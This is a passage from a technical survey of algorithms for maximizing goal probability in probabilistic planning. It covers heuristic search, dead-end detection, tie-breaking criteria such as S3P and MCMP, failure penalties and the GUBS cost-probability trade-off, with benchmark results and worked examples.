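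Steinmetz and colleagues ran a much broader test, comparing value iteration with AO*, LRTDP and five depth-first searches. They also varied the dead-end detector, the version of FRET and the rules for choosing what to explore next. Their 1,089 problems came from planning competitions, from transport, rover and purchasing tasks, and from simulated attacks on computer networks, where the goal is to break in. Each run had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory.

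In 925 of the problems, no state can recur, for example because each step uses up part of a budget or because an attacker can try each exploit only once. These problems have no traps, so the search does not need FRET. The other 164 problems have loops. The table shows how many problems each method solved exactly, with and without dead-end detection.

| Method | No loops (925), without | No loops (925), with | Loops (164), without | Loops (164), with |
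|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 546 | 658 | 81 | 83 |
| LRTDP alone | 581 | 718 | – | – |
| LRTDP in FRET | – | – | 81 | 84 |
| LRTDP in FRET-π | – | – | 96 | 105 |

On problems without loops, dead-end detection helped more than search. Adding it to value iteration solved 112 more problems, while switching to LRTDP without it solved only 35 more. LRTDP with dead-end detection solved 172 more than plain value iteration. This exceeds the sum of the separate gains because search also uses the zero goal probability of detected dead ends to reject actions.

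On problems with loops, the original FRET was hardly better than value iteration, and FRET-π was clearly better than both. On the 15 Exploding Blocks problems, value iteration with dead-end detection solved 6, the same as FRET, so most of the advantage in the earlier test probably came from the detection. FRET-π solved 14 with LRTDP and all 15 with the best depth-first search.

Search helped little on problems that value iteration could already solve. If such a problem had no loops, value iteration was often faster because it updated each state only once. LRTDP often visited a tenth as many states but updated them repeatedly. On the network attack problems, LRTDP visited almost every state that value iteration did and solved the same number of problems.

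In TriangleTireworld, a domain about driving across a triangular road network, Steinmetz and colleagues did better than search by merging states that behave identically and then running value iteration. They reached a side length of 74, while the domain's standard problems stop at 20.

### Stopping at a threshold

If a user only needs to know whether P* reaches some threshold, the planner can often stop the search early. It keeps a lower bound for each state as well as the optimistic upper bound. It returns a suitable policy as soon as the lower bound at the start reaches the threshold, and it reports that no such policy exists as soon as the upper bound there falls below the threshold. If the courier's employer asks for 0.98, the planner can stop after examining "direct". If a user wants P* to within a given error, the planner can stop when the gap between the two bounds at the start is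 no larger than that error.

On the problems without loops, early stopping raised the number solved by about 8 percent at a threshold of 0.2 and 7 percent at 0.9. Thresholds in between were harder, because the lower bound has to rise further to show that a plan can meet the threshold, or the upper bound has to fall further to show that none can. The network attacks were an exception because an attacker's best chance was usually small, so the upper bound soon fell below 0.2 but took a long time to fall below 0.1. This is a problem for a defender, who may want to know whether the chance of a break-in exceeds 0.01.

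Finding the best policy can be much easier than proving that it is the best. A version of AO* that kept only a lower bound found an optimal policy sooner than LRTDP in 56 percent of the cases that Steinmetz and colleagues compared. But without an upper bound, it generally had to explore every reachable state to prove that the policy was optimal.

Early stopping hardly helped FRET-π on problems with loops, because the algorithm either solved a problem completely or ran out of time or memory with its bounds still at 0 and 1.

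### Estimates that use the real odds

An estimate that assumes the agent can choose the outcomes of chance events shows only whether success is possible. It assigns 1 to a state from which the agent succeeds one time in a thousand, the same as to a state from which it always succeeds. *Pattern Databases for Goal-Probability Maximization in Probabilistic Planning* (Klößner, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced estimates that take the probabilities into account.

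A pattern is a small set of variables. The planner ignores the rest, solves the resulting small MDP exactly, and stores the goal probabilities in a table. During the search, it looks up each new state in this table. Ignoring variables can remove obstacles but never add any, so the stored probability is never below P*.

In Klößner and colleagues' example, a truck must deliver a package by driving along two roads in sequence. Each road is clear with probability 0.8 and otherwise permanently blocked, so P* is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Letting the planner choose whether each road is clear gives an estimate of 1. A pattern with the truck, the package and only one of the roads gives 0.8, whichever road it includes. Multiplying the estimates from the two patterns gives exactly 0.64, whereas taking the smaller one gives 0.8.

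Multiplying the estimates can give a value below the true probability, which could make the search reject the best action. Suppose a single coin toss sets two switches, and the goal requires both to be on. Heads turns both on, and tails turns both off for good. The true probability is 0.5, and so is the estimate for each switch alone, but the product is 0.25.

Klößner and colleagues prove that the product is admissible if no action has a truly uncertain effect in more than one pattern. An action that either has one particular effect or does nothing does not count as uncertain, because the agent can repeat it until it works. The truck's two patterns qualify because the pattern that ignores the second road also ignores the possibility of a permanent blockage there, so the truck can keep trying.

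On 1,542 problems without loops, search without any estimate solved 897. Adding a standard dead-end detector lowered this to 856, because the detector took more time than it saved. Search with the best pattern databases solved 994, but it solved 981 with the same patterns when they treated chance outcomes as choices, so using the actual probabilities added only 13. The comparison left out the detector that had done best on such problems in 2016, which checks estimated costs against the remaining budget.

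On 360 problems with loops and a limited resource, the totals were 274 for patterns with the real odds, 262 for the same patterns without the odds, and 197 for the standard detector. On 174 other problems with loops, the standard detector led 101 to 99.

Using the real probabilities helped most in the network-attack problems, where many exploits succeed or fail independently. The search generated about 20 million states on average when the patterns treated chance outcomes as choices. It generated about 4 million when the patterns used the real probabilities and the search took the smallest estimate, and about 0.6 million when it multiplied the estimates instead.

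### Planners, model checkers and the current state of the field

Model checkers, by contrast, usually handle large problems by building the whole model but storing it compactly, in data structures that exploit repetition. To compare the two approaches, Klauck and colleagues wrote translators between PPDDL, the planners' language, and Jani, a language for model checkers. They then ran three model checkers (PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset) and two planners on problems from both fields.

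Each field's tools did better overall on that field's own problems, although the other field's tools were among the best in some domains. Many model-checking problems consist of nearly identical components, which compact storage handles extremely well. They also use a lot of arithmetic, which is cumbersome to write in PPDDL. Planning problems have less repetition, or their repetition is harder to detect. With compact storage, reordering the variables in the input file may also change a tool's performance enormously. Average results over such a collection therefore depend heavily on who wrote the problems.

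The two fields have since borrowed from each other. Klauck and colleagues added a preliminary version of heuristic search with FRET to the Modest Toolset, and their translators contributed to the 2019 edition of QComp, a comparison of verification tools. Planners have also adopted linear programs over expected visits, which need no trap elimination. In the 2021 tests, however, planners using these programs solved at most 514 of the 1,542 problems without loops.

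By 2023, the organizers of QComp considered tools for basic properties mature. That year's edition turned to harder questions, such as temporal-logic tasks, as *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains. The 2026 guide by Hartmanns and colleagues recommends ordinary or optimistic value iteration as a default, but it compares model checkers, not planners.

Recent planning research has mostly been on related problems. *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2024) presents CG-iLAO*, a search algorithm with a total coverage of 1,300 against 1,202 for LRTDP, but it minimizes expected cost with a finite penalty for dead ends. Klößner, Torralba and colleagues (2024) developed a more general kind of abstraction than pattern databases, also for expected cost. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability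 Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) does address goal probability, for agents that cannot fully observe their state. Its algorithm keeps bounds on the maximum probability and outperformed existing methods on almost all the paper's benchmarks. No paper title in the proceedings of the *35th International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling* (2025) mentions goal probability, though titles are weak evidence of what a field is working on.

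The 2021 tests therefore still seem to be the best broad measure of how well exact MAXPROB planners perform. With limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory, the best configuration solved 64 percent of the problems without loops.

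## Choosing the cheapest of the safest plans

Many policies may attain P*, including one in which the courier waits a million steps before setting out. Planners usually break such ties with a lexicographic criterion, which compares policies first by goal probability and then by cost only when the probabilities are equal.

Ordinary expected cost can't be used to choose among the safest plans when failed runs keep incurring costs in a dead end, because it is then infinite. Researchers have proposed two finite measures. One is the average cost of successful runs. The other is the average cost of all runs, counting a failed run's costs only until it enters a dead end. The two measures sometimes favor different plans.

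### Averaging over successful runs

Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, introduced the S3P criterion. Among the policies with the highest goal probability, it selects the one whose successful runs have the lowest average cost. Kolobov and colleagues (2012) proposed the same ordering for a class of problems called iSSPUDE, in which dead ends are unavoidable and entering one has infinite cost. If every action has a positive cost, the two criteria select the same policies. Under both, the courier leaves at once, because waiting only adds to the cost of a successful run.

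In an example from Teichteil-Königsbuch, the start state offers action a₁, which costs 1, and action a₂, which costs 2. Each reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a halfway state. There, one more action costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. Both policies succeed with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Under a₁, a run succeeds at a cost of 1 with probability 0.9 and at a cost of 2 with probability 0.05, so the average cost of a successful run is (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.95, or about 1.05. Under a₂, the average is about 2.05, so S3P selects a₁.

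The example also has an action a₃ that gives the agent a reward of 1 unit but succeeds only 5 percent of the time. Staying in the dead end has zero cost here, so all three actions have finite ordinary expected cost. Action a₃ has the lowest, at −0.9, so a planner that minimized expected cost would choose a policy that nearly always fails.

Discounting future costs also keeps the total finite, but it lets costs incurred after a failure affect the choice of plan. In one of Teichteil-Königsbuch's tests, an agent on a grid can take either of two routes, each through a pair of doors. Crossing a door makes the goal disappear with probability 0.25. If that happens, every later move costs an extra 1 unit on one route and 3 on the other. Both routes have the same goal probability, but the route with the higher surcharge costs less if the goal remains. Planners that minimized discounted cost took the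 other route because failure cost less there. The S3P planner ignored the surcharges and took the route that costs less when the agent reaches the goal. The largest test problem had only 247 states, so these experiments show how the criteria differ but not how well the method scales.

### The two-stage method

Both 2012 papers first solve for probability and then for cost. In the form that Kolobov and colleagues give, the method has four steps:

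1. Compute P*(s) for every state s.
2. Remove the dead ends, and in every other state keep only the actions that attain P*, meaning those for which Σ T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′) = P*(s).
3. Replace each transition probability T(s, a, s′) with T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′) / P*(s).
4. Find the policy with the lowest expected cost in the resulting problem.

The new probabilities in step 3 describe only the runs that succeed. Suppose that in state s the agent takes an action a that survived step 2, and then acts as safely as possible. It reaches the goal with probability P*(s), and it moves to s′ and later reaches the goal with probability T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability that the agent moved to s′, given that it succeeded. A move to a dead end gets probability 0, because no successful run contains one. The new probabilities for each action add up to 1.

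The reweighted problem has no dead ends, and some policy in it reaches the goal with certainty. It is therefore an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, and standard methods can solve its Bellman equation:

C(s) = min over the remaining actions a of { c(s, a) + Σ [T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′) / P*(s)] · C(s′) },

where c(s, a) is the cost of action a, and C is 0 at the goal.

In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, P* is 0.95 at the start and 0.5 in the halfway state. Step 2 removes a₃, whose goal probability is only 0.05. Under a₁, the chance of passing through the halfway state falls from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.053, because half of the runs that go there fail. From the halfway state, the agent now reaches the goal with certainty at a cost of 1. The expected cost of a₁ is therefore 1 + 0.053 × 1, or about 1.05, the same as before.

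Step 2 doesn't remove actions that only delay the decision. An action that keeps the agent at the start also attains 0.95, just as "wait" attains 0.999 for the courier. Step 4 rejects such an action if it has a positive cost, because repeating it forever would have infinite cost. If waiting is free, however, value iteration that starts from a cost of 0 keeps the cost of waiting at 0 and returns a policy that waits forever. Teichteil-Königsbuch therefore proves that the method works only for problems in which every action outside the goal has a positive cost. An optimal policy exists even with free or negative-cost actions, but these equations may fail to find it.

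The resulting policy takes one fixed action in each state, so breaking ties by cost requires no memory or randomness. Heuristic search can handle steps 1 and 4 on large problems, but only step 1 needs FRET, which slows down when success is certain.

### Min-cost given max-prob

Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, proposed a different tie-breaker called min-cost given max-prob (MCMP). It also starts with the policies that attain P*, but it averages cost over all runs, including the cost of failed runs before they reach a dead end. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* describes a give-up action that ends a run once the goal is out of reach, so that no more cost accumulates.

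The method uses a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. Each variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. One can picture a unit of probability entering at the start and flowing through the states. The flow out of a state, out(s), is the sum of x(s, a) over its actions. The flow in, in(s), is the sum of x(s′, a) · T(s′, a, s) over all the states and actions that may lead to s. Writing p_max for P*(s₀), the program is:

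- minimize Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a)
- with out(s₀) ≤ in(s₀) + 1 at the start
- out(s) ≤ in(s) at every other non-goal state
- a total flow into the goal states of exactly p_max
- and no negative x(s, a).

An earlier linear program finds p_max by maximizing the flow into the goal states under the same flow constraints.

The inequalities allow flow to stop at any state, which means giving up there without penalty. But the flow into the goal must total p_max, the highest value possible. If flow stopped at a state from which the goal was still reachable, the plan would lose some chance of success that it could not make up elsewhere. Flow can therefore stop only in dead ends in any solution.

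For the courier, "wait" adds equally to the flow in and out of the start, so the first constraint reduces to x(direct) + x(careful) ≤ 1. The flow into the goal, 0.99 · x(direct) + 0.999 · x(careful), must equal 0.999, which requires x(careful) = 1 and x(direct) = 0. Waiting adds cost without adding to the goal flow, so x(wait) = 0 and the minimum cost is 20.

The two-stage method can solve the same problem if it skips the reweighting in step 3 and treats each dead end as a place to stop at no cost. But the linear program can be much faster. Trevizan and colleagues solve it with heuristic search, which avoids listing every state, and report running up to ten times as fast as the state of the art.

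### Whether a failed run's cost should count

S3P and MCMP can choose opposite policies. Take two policies, A and B, that both succeed with probability 1/3 and have these average costs:

| Policy | Success probability | Average cost of successful runs (S3P) | Average cost of failed runs | Average cost of all runs (MCMP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 16/3 | 7/3 | 10/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

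S3P selects B because its successful runs cost less. MCMP selects A because two runs in three fail, and A's savings on failed runs outweigh the extra cost of its successful ones.

Suppose a factory makes a part by this process. A failed attempt ruins the material, and the factory starts again until it has a good part. This takes three attempts on average, so the expected cost of a good part is 3 × 10/3 = 10 under A and 3 × 4 = 12 under B. Because the factory also pays for failed attempts, A is the right choice. MCMP selects A, while S3P selects B, which costs 20 percent more.

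In *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, Roche, Watanabe and Chanel argue for counting the cost of successful runs only. Their example is a fleet of firefighting drones. A drone that crashes after ten seconds does nothing to put out the fire, and the operator wants to know how often drones fail and how quickly the others arrive. If the costs in the table were minutes of flight, both policies would get a third of the drones to the fire, but B would get them there sooner.

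The argument depends on what the cost represents and on what happens after a failure. If the cost were fuel, the fuel used on failed flights would count too. And if the operator launched a replacement after each crash, time spent on failed flights would delay the eventual arrival. A would then be better, as it is for the factory.

Roche and colleagues also warn that averaging cost over all runs favors policies that fail at low cost. In their example, a safe policy always succeeds at a cost of 20. A risky one succeeds with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25 and otherwise fails at a cost of 5. Without a penalty for failure, the risky policy's average cost is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5 = 13, which is lower than the safe policy's even though the risky policy succeeds less often and costs more when it does. MCMP avoids this mistake because it compares success probabilities first, but among equally safe policies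 it still favors those that fail at low cost, as its choice of A shows.

The disagreement matters less when failure is rare. Suppose two policies both succeed with probability p, but the first costs less when it succeeds and the second costs less when it fails. Under MCMP, the second policy is better only if (1 − p) times its saving on a failed run exceeds p times its extra cost on a successful one. The saving must be more than half the extra cost at p = 1/3, and more than 999 times the extra cost at p = 0.999. When p = 1, no runs fail, and both criteria reduce to ordinary expected cost.

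### Paying any price for a small gain

Both criteria still put probability strictly before cost, which Freire and Delgado (2017) object to in *GUBS*. Their first theorem states that for any cost difference L, however large, and any probability difference δ, however small, there is a problem with two policies where one has a goal probability higher by less than δ, but its successful runs cost over L more than the other's. A lexicographic criterion always selects the more expensive policy.

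The proof uses a single decision between two actions. Action a reaches the goal with certainty at a cost above L + 1. Action b costs 1 and reaches the goal with a probability between 1 − δ and 1. The criterion selects a because it is safer, however large L is and however small δ is. In another of their examples, one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000 and the other with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The criterion selects the first policy, which costs 999 units more and raises the probability of success by 0.01.

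Freire and Delgado also describe a person who wants to cross a river with a waterfall downstream. The person can walk to a perfectly safe bridge 10,000 meters upstream, or walk part of the way and swim. Each attempt to swim forward succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise, the current carries the swimmer one square toward the waterfall. If the river is five squares wide and the waterfall is 100 squares downstream, the swimmer's chance of going over it is less than one in 10⁶³. Under a lexicographic criterion, the person still walks to the bridge.

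The theorem proves that such problems exist but doesn't show that they are common. Roche and colleagues provide some evidence on realistic costs. They measured how much the cost of successful runs falls when a planner may accept a lower success probability than S3P does. The average saving was between 10 and 23 percent on nine problems about driving with a limited supply of spare tires, and between 23 and 50 percent on seven versions of the river problem. However, each average covers 20 evenly spaced success thresholds, many of them far below the maximum. The figures therefore show that requiring the maximum success probability can add substantial cost, but not how much a planner would save by accepting a probability slightly below it.

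The main defense of the criterion is that, for some failures, no saving justifies a higher risk. Kolobov and colleagues contrast two cases. Someone who has forgotten about a concert in another city can hire a business jet, which will almost certainly arrive in time, or take a much cheaper flight with a connection they might miss. They should take the cheaper flight, because missing the concert would lose them only the price of the ticket. The Everest climber would not accept a higher risk of death for any saving, and so should choose the route with the highest probability of success and consider cost only when several routes tie.

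The Everest example works only if death is the sole way to fail. Suppose one plan has a 0.60 probability of reaching the summit and a 0.05 probability of killing the climber, while another has probabilities of 0.59 and 0.001. In all other cases the climber turns back alive. The lexicographic criterion selects the first plan because it counts turning back and dying equally as failures. If the goal were changed to "come home alive", the best plan would be to stay at home. The defense is more convincing for a reactor shutdown, where failing to reach the goal is itself the disaster.

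Kolobov and colleagues prove that in any given problem, a large enough finite penalty for failure leads to the same policies as the criterion. Anyone who rejects the criterion's choice in that problem must therefore penalize failure less.

### When two probabilities count as equal

To apply a lexicographic criterion, a planner must determine whether two probabilities are exactly equal, and ordinary computer arithmetic isn't always precise enough. In the river example, swimming succeeds with a probability that differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁶³. Floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so they can't distinguish this probability from 1. A planner may therefore treat the bridge and the swim as tied and choose the swim because it is cheaper. Most people would probably agree with this choice, but it violates the criterion the planner is supposed to follow.

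Rounding can also make two equally safe plans appear to differ. Suppose one route reaches the goal through two outcomes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and another through a single outcome with probability 0.3. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. A planner that tests for exact equality would discard the second route, even if the first route's cost were a thousand times higher.

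The usual solution is a tolerance ε, meant to absorb rounding errors. The planner keeps every action whose value is within ε of the best, then chooses the one with the lowest cost. The size of ε can therefore also determine how much risk the planner accepts. For the courier, the goal probabilities of "careful" and "direct" differ by 0.009. With a tolerance of 0.001, the planner keeps only "careful", at a cost of 20. With a tolerance of 0.01, it keeps both and chooses "direct", which costs 1 but is ten times as likely to fail.

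Small losses in the probability of success can also add up. Suppose a delivery has 100 legs, each with a safe road and a cheaper shortcut that loses the parcel with probability 0.0009. A planner with a tolerance of 0.001 takes the shortcut on every leg, because each one alone lowers the probability of success by less than 0.001. The probability of delivery falls from 1 to about 0.914.

MCMP's linear program avoids this accumulation because its requirement applies to the whole plan, but it is still sensitive to errors in p_max. If the computed value is slightly too high, no plan can meet it, so the program has no exact solution. If it is slightly too low, the program returns a plan that is cheaper but slightly less likely to reach the goal. With 0.9989 in place of 0.999, the courier would choose at random, going directly about one time in ninety.

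If interval iteration gives two actions bounds that don't overlap, the action with the higher bounds is certainly safer. If the bounds overlap, the actions may be tied or merely close, and in general only exact arithmetic or a separate proof can establish a tie.

Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, build a tolerance into a method for more complicated tasks, in which the agent has to satisfy a temporal-logic formula, for example by visiting several places in order while avoiding another. Among the policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1, the method minimizes a list of costs in order of priority. At each level, it keeps the actions within ε of the best and considers only those at the next level. Some of the costs are sums, such as total distance. Others are the highest cost of any single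 step, which is useful if one dangerous move could ruin the mission.

The waiting trap returns with costs of this second kind. Once an agent has taken a step that costs 30, it can wander forever without raising its maximum, as long as no later step costs more than 30. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a time limit and a large penalty for failing to finish. They tested the method on a grid where moves sometimes slip in the wrong direction. To cross the grid, the agent had to pass through one of two gateway cells, which cost 90 and 30. It used the one that cost 30, both when it only had to reach a goal and when it also had to visit other cells in order.

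However, the time limit and the penalty change the problem. In the first test, the limit was 200 steps and the penalty was 1,000,000. Any move can slip, so no policy is certain to finish within 200 steps, and a large penalty for failure replaces the requirement of success with probability 1. With this penalty, lowering the worst step from 90 to 30 justifies an extra failure risk of up to about 0.00006. The tolerance now applies to expected cost instead of probability, so with ε = 1, a single decision could add about one in a million to the risk of failure.

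## Trading a little success probability for a lower cost

Crispino (2023) points out in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta* that a traveler who follows a lexicographic criterion might leave for the airport days early to maximize the chance of catching a flight. Most people would accept a slightly higher risk of missing it, and a planner that does the same needs a way to weigh risk against cost.

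### A price for failure

The simplest way to trade success probability for a lower cost is to impose a fixed dead-end penalty, D, whenever the agent fails. The planner then minimizes the expected sum of the action costs and any penalty. Kolobov and colleagues call these problems fSSPUDE, short for stochastic shortest path problems with unavoidable dead ends and a finite penalty.

For the courier, "direct" has an expected cost of 1 + 0.01 × D, and "careful" has an expected cost of 20 + 0.001 × D. "Careful" has the lower expected cost when 0.009 × D exceeds 19, or when D is above about 2,111.

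The penalty also caps the extra cost the agent will accept for safety at D × δ, where δ is the increase in the probability of success. With D = 3,000, the 0.009 increase from "careful" justifies an extra cost of up to 27, so the courier chooses "careful" if its cost is below 28 and "direct" if that cost is above 28.

### The option to give up

A penalty that applies only in dead ends can make a dead end look better than a state from which the agent might still succeed. Suppose the penalty D is 1,000 and a state's only action costs 10.01, reaches the goal with probability 0.01, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from this state is 10.01 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,000.01, which is more than the cost of a dead end. Raising D to 2,000 would correct the order here, but the same problem would arise if the action cost 20.01.

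Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state by paying D. No state can then cost more than D, and the Bellman equation for cost becomes

J(s) = min{ D, min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · J(s′) ] },

where J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, including any penalty. The planner doesn't need a list of dead ends beforehand, because their costs rise during the calculation until they reach D.

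The same rule can be expressed as an extra action, "give up", which costs D and always leads to the goal. Every state then has a sure way to reach the goal, so the problem becomes an ordinary SSP that standard algorithms can solve. The planning package mGPT used this rule in 2005, before Kolobov and colleagues worked out the theory.

In the modified problem, giving up counts as reaching the goal, so the optimal policy always reaches the goal with probability 1. To find the policy's real probability of success, one has to evaluate it in the original model and count giving up as failure.

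| Penalty D | Courier's choice | Real goal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.01 | give up | 0 |
| About 1.01 to 2,111 | direct | 0.99 |
| Above about 2,111 | careful | 0.999 |

As the first row shows, the agent gives up whenever trying costs more than D, even if it would be certain to reach the goal. For example, if a perfectly safe route costs 1,200 and D is 1,000, the agent gives up at once. This is sensible for the person with a concert ticket in another city if the trip costs more than the concert is worth, but it would be a poor rule for shutting down a reactor unless D was very large.

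### How large the penalty has to be

Theorem 7 of Kolobov and colleagues states that, for every problem, the penalty method has the same optimal policies as the lexicographic criterion when D is above some threshold. As D grows, the expected penalty outweighs any difference in action costs, so only policies with the highest goal probability can remain optimal.

A proof by Freire and Delgado gives a rough estimate of the threshold. The penalty D is large enough to favor the safer of two policies if it exceeds that policy's cost divided by the difference between the two policies' goal probabilities. For the courier, this is 20 / 0.009, or about 2,222, slightly above the exact value of 2,111. If "careful" succeeded with probability 0.9900001, D would have to exceed 190 million. A user therefore needs some idea of how close the best policies are in goal probability to know whether D is large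 enough.

Theorem 7 is slightly too strong when some failure is unavoidable. The penalty method counts the cost of failed runs, whereas the lexicographic criterion of Kolobov and colleagues breaks ties by the cost of successful runs only. Take the previous section's policies A and B, which both succeed with probability 1/3. With a penalty of D for failure, A's expected cost is 10/3 + 2D/3 and B's is 4 + 2D/3, so the penalty method selects A for every D. But B's successful runs cost less, so the lexicographic criterion selects B. Freire and Delgado prove a narrower result. A large enough D always favors the policy with the higher goal probability, but the penalty method is guaranteed to break ties as the lexicographic criterion does only between policies that are certain to succeed.

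Below the threshold, D is a poor guide to how safe the chosen policy will be. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability. Another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With D = 4, the first also has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so a planner may return either policy, even though the first fails half the time.

Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, but they write that a suitable value is usually easy to guess, as it was in their tests. Choosing a very large value to be safe can slow the planner down. For example, if the only action in a dead end costs 1 and changes nothing, each update raises the dead end's estimated cost by 1, so an estimate that starts at 0 needs D updates to reach D. The tests with D at 500 million were still fast because the planner recognized most dead ends immediately.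 When Kolobov and colleagues turned off the estimates that made this possible, running times rose by orders of magnitude.

### A bonus for reaching the goal

Freire and Delgado wanted a criterion whose parameters would have the same meaning in every problem. Their proposal, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives each run a score:

- u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal
- u(C) if it does not.

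Here C is the total cost of the run and K is a fixed bonus for success. The utility u(C) falls as the cost rises and stays between U_min and U_max. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

If K is greater than U_max − U_min, every successful run scores higher than every failed one, because a successful run scores at least U_min + K, which is more than U_max, the most a failed run can score. Between two successful runs, the one with the lower cost scores higher.

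An agent can rank runs this way without maximizing goal probability. Each policy gives a probability distribution over runs, and a small risk of a failed run may be worth taking if it greatly reduces the cost of the successful ones.

Suppose the courier's utility is u(C) = exp(−0.1 × C), which is 1 at zero cost and approaches 0 as the cost grows. If costs keep accumulating in the dead end, a failed run scores 0. The expected scores are then:

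- direct: 0.99 × (exp(−0.1) + K), or about 0.896 + 0.99 × K
- careful: 0.999 × (exp(−2) + K), or about 0.135 + 0.999 × K.

"Careful" wins when 0.009 × K exceeds about 0.761, so when K is above about 84.5.

Freire and Delgado also derive a limit on how much goal probability the agent can give up in any problem. Let P be the goal probability of the safer policy and P′ that of the riskier one. At worst, every run of the safer policy is extremely expensive, and its expected score is U_min + K × P. At best, the riskier policy succeeds at no cost, while its failed runs accumulate cost forever. Its expected score is then P′ × U_max + (1 − P′) × U_min + K × P′. The riskier policy can therefore win only if

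P′ / P > K / (K + U_max − U_min).

When utility ranges from 0 to 1, an agent with K = 1 never accepts less than half of the best available probability. This minimum rises to 95 percent with K = 19 and to 99.9 percent with K = 999. For the courier, 0.99 / 0.999 equals 110/111, so a K of 110 guarantees that the agent chooses "careful" whatever the two actions cost. The exact threshold of 84.5 is lower because it is calculated from the actual costs.

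### When past spending changes the plan

Under GUBS, the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already incurred. With K = 50, a courier that starts with no prior cost chooses "direct", but one that has already incurred 6 units on the way to the start chooses "careful". Incurring a further cost of 20 instead of 1 lowers the utility of a successful run by about 0.77 in the first case but only about 0.42 in the second, because the utility curve flattens as costs rise, while the bonus for success stays the same. The policy therefore has to track past cost and can't just assign one fixed action to each state.

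In principle, the planner might need a separate decision for every amount the agent could have spent, and that list may have no end. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, solve this problem for exponential utilities like the courier's, a special case they call eGUBS. If a policy ignores past spending, its expected score from state s after the agent has spent C is

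exp(−0.1 × C) × V(s) + K × P(s),

where V(s) is the expected utility of the cost still to come and P(s) is the goal probability. As C grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second stays the same. Beyond some amount, C_max, the optimal policy no longer changes. It then maximizes goal probability and uses the utility of the remaining cost only to break ties.

For the courier with K = 50, C_max is about 5.25. A GUBS agent with a high enough accumulated cost therefore behaves like a lexicographic one, even when the gain in success probability is tiny. If "careful" raised that probability by only one in ten million, a courier with an accumulated cost of 120 would still choose it, at a further cost of 20 instead of 1.

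The algorithm eGUBS-VI uses C_max to find an exact solution:

1. Find the policy that is optimal beyond C_max, then use its values to calculate C_max.
2. List every amount the agent could have spent up to C_max. If all costs are whole numbers, these are 0, 1, 2 and so on.
3. Work down the list from the highest amount, choosing the best action for each state at each amount.

Every action outside the goal has a positive cost, so it always leads to a higher accumulated cost, for which the algorithm has already found the answer. An earlier algorithm by Freire and Delgado also worked backwards, but the user had to supply the maximum cost and the result was only approximate.

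The exact policy can use a lot of memory, because it stores an action for each state at each amount. Freire and colleagues tried letting the policy change only at a few selected amounts. In two test problems, where C_max was 44 and 123, five well-chosen amounts gave a score very close to the optimum. The most useful amounts were low, where the agent still has the most to gain by saving money.

Crispino later developed eGUBS-AO*, which uses heuristic search to avoid examining every combination of state and accumulated cost. It can do better than the simpler eGUBS-VI when a good estimate is available to guide the search or when the problem is very large, but eGUBS-VI may be faster in other cases.

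Both algorithms plan everything before the agent moves. Crispino, Freire and Delgado's *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* presents a method that plans one step at a time. Before each move, it simulates many runs from the current state, scores each with the GUBS formula, and picks the action with the best average. With 100 simulations per move, it came close to the optimal goal probability in the Triangle Tireworld driving problem. It did less well on the river problem and on another grid problem, Navigation, though it usually favored the right first move.

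Agents that don't know the transition probabilities can also use two versions of Q-learning, a method that learns the value of actions from experience. Both keep a separate value for each state, action and amount spent. The simpler version updates the values for every possible amount after each move, because past spending doesn't affect where an action leads.

### Crossing the river

Freire and Delgado compared GUBS with the penalty method and with discounting on the river problem, in which a person can swim across a river above a waterfall or walk to a safe bridge. The grid was 5 squares wide and 100 long, and every step cost 1. The person started next to the waterfall and had to reach the opposite bank, also next to the waterfall. Crossing by the bridge took 201 steps and always succeeded. A swimmer drifted one square downstream with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and otherwise moved in the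 chosen direction.

For each current, they varied one parameter per method:

| Method | Parameter | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| GUBS, with u(C) = exp(−0.1 × C) | K | 83 values from 0 to 30 |
| Penalty | D | 72 values from 1 to 10,000 |
| Discounting | γ | 16 values from 0.75 to 0.999999999 |

With K = 1, GUBS reached the goal with probability above 0.96 in all three currents, although the theoretical guarantee is only 0.5. Larger values of K, D and γ led to safer, higher-cost routes. At the two weaker currents, walking part of the way and then swimming was almost certain to succeed, and none of the methods used the bridge. With a drift probability of 0.8, GUBS and discounting both used the bridge at their highest settings, but the penalty method did not, even with D = 10,000.

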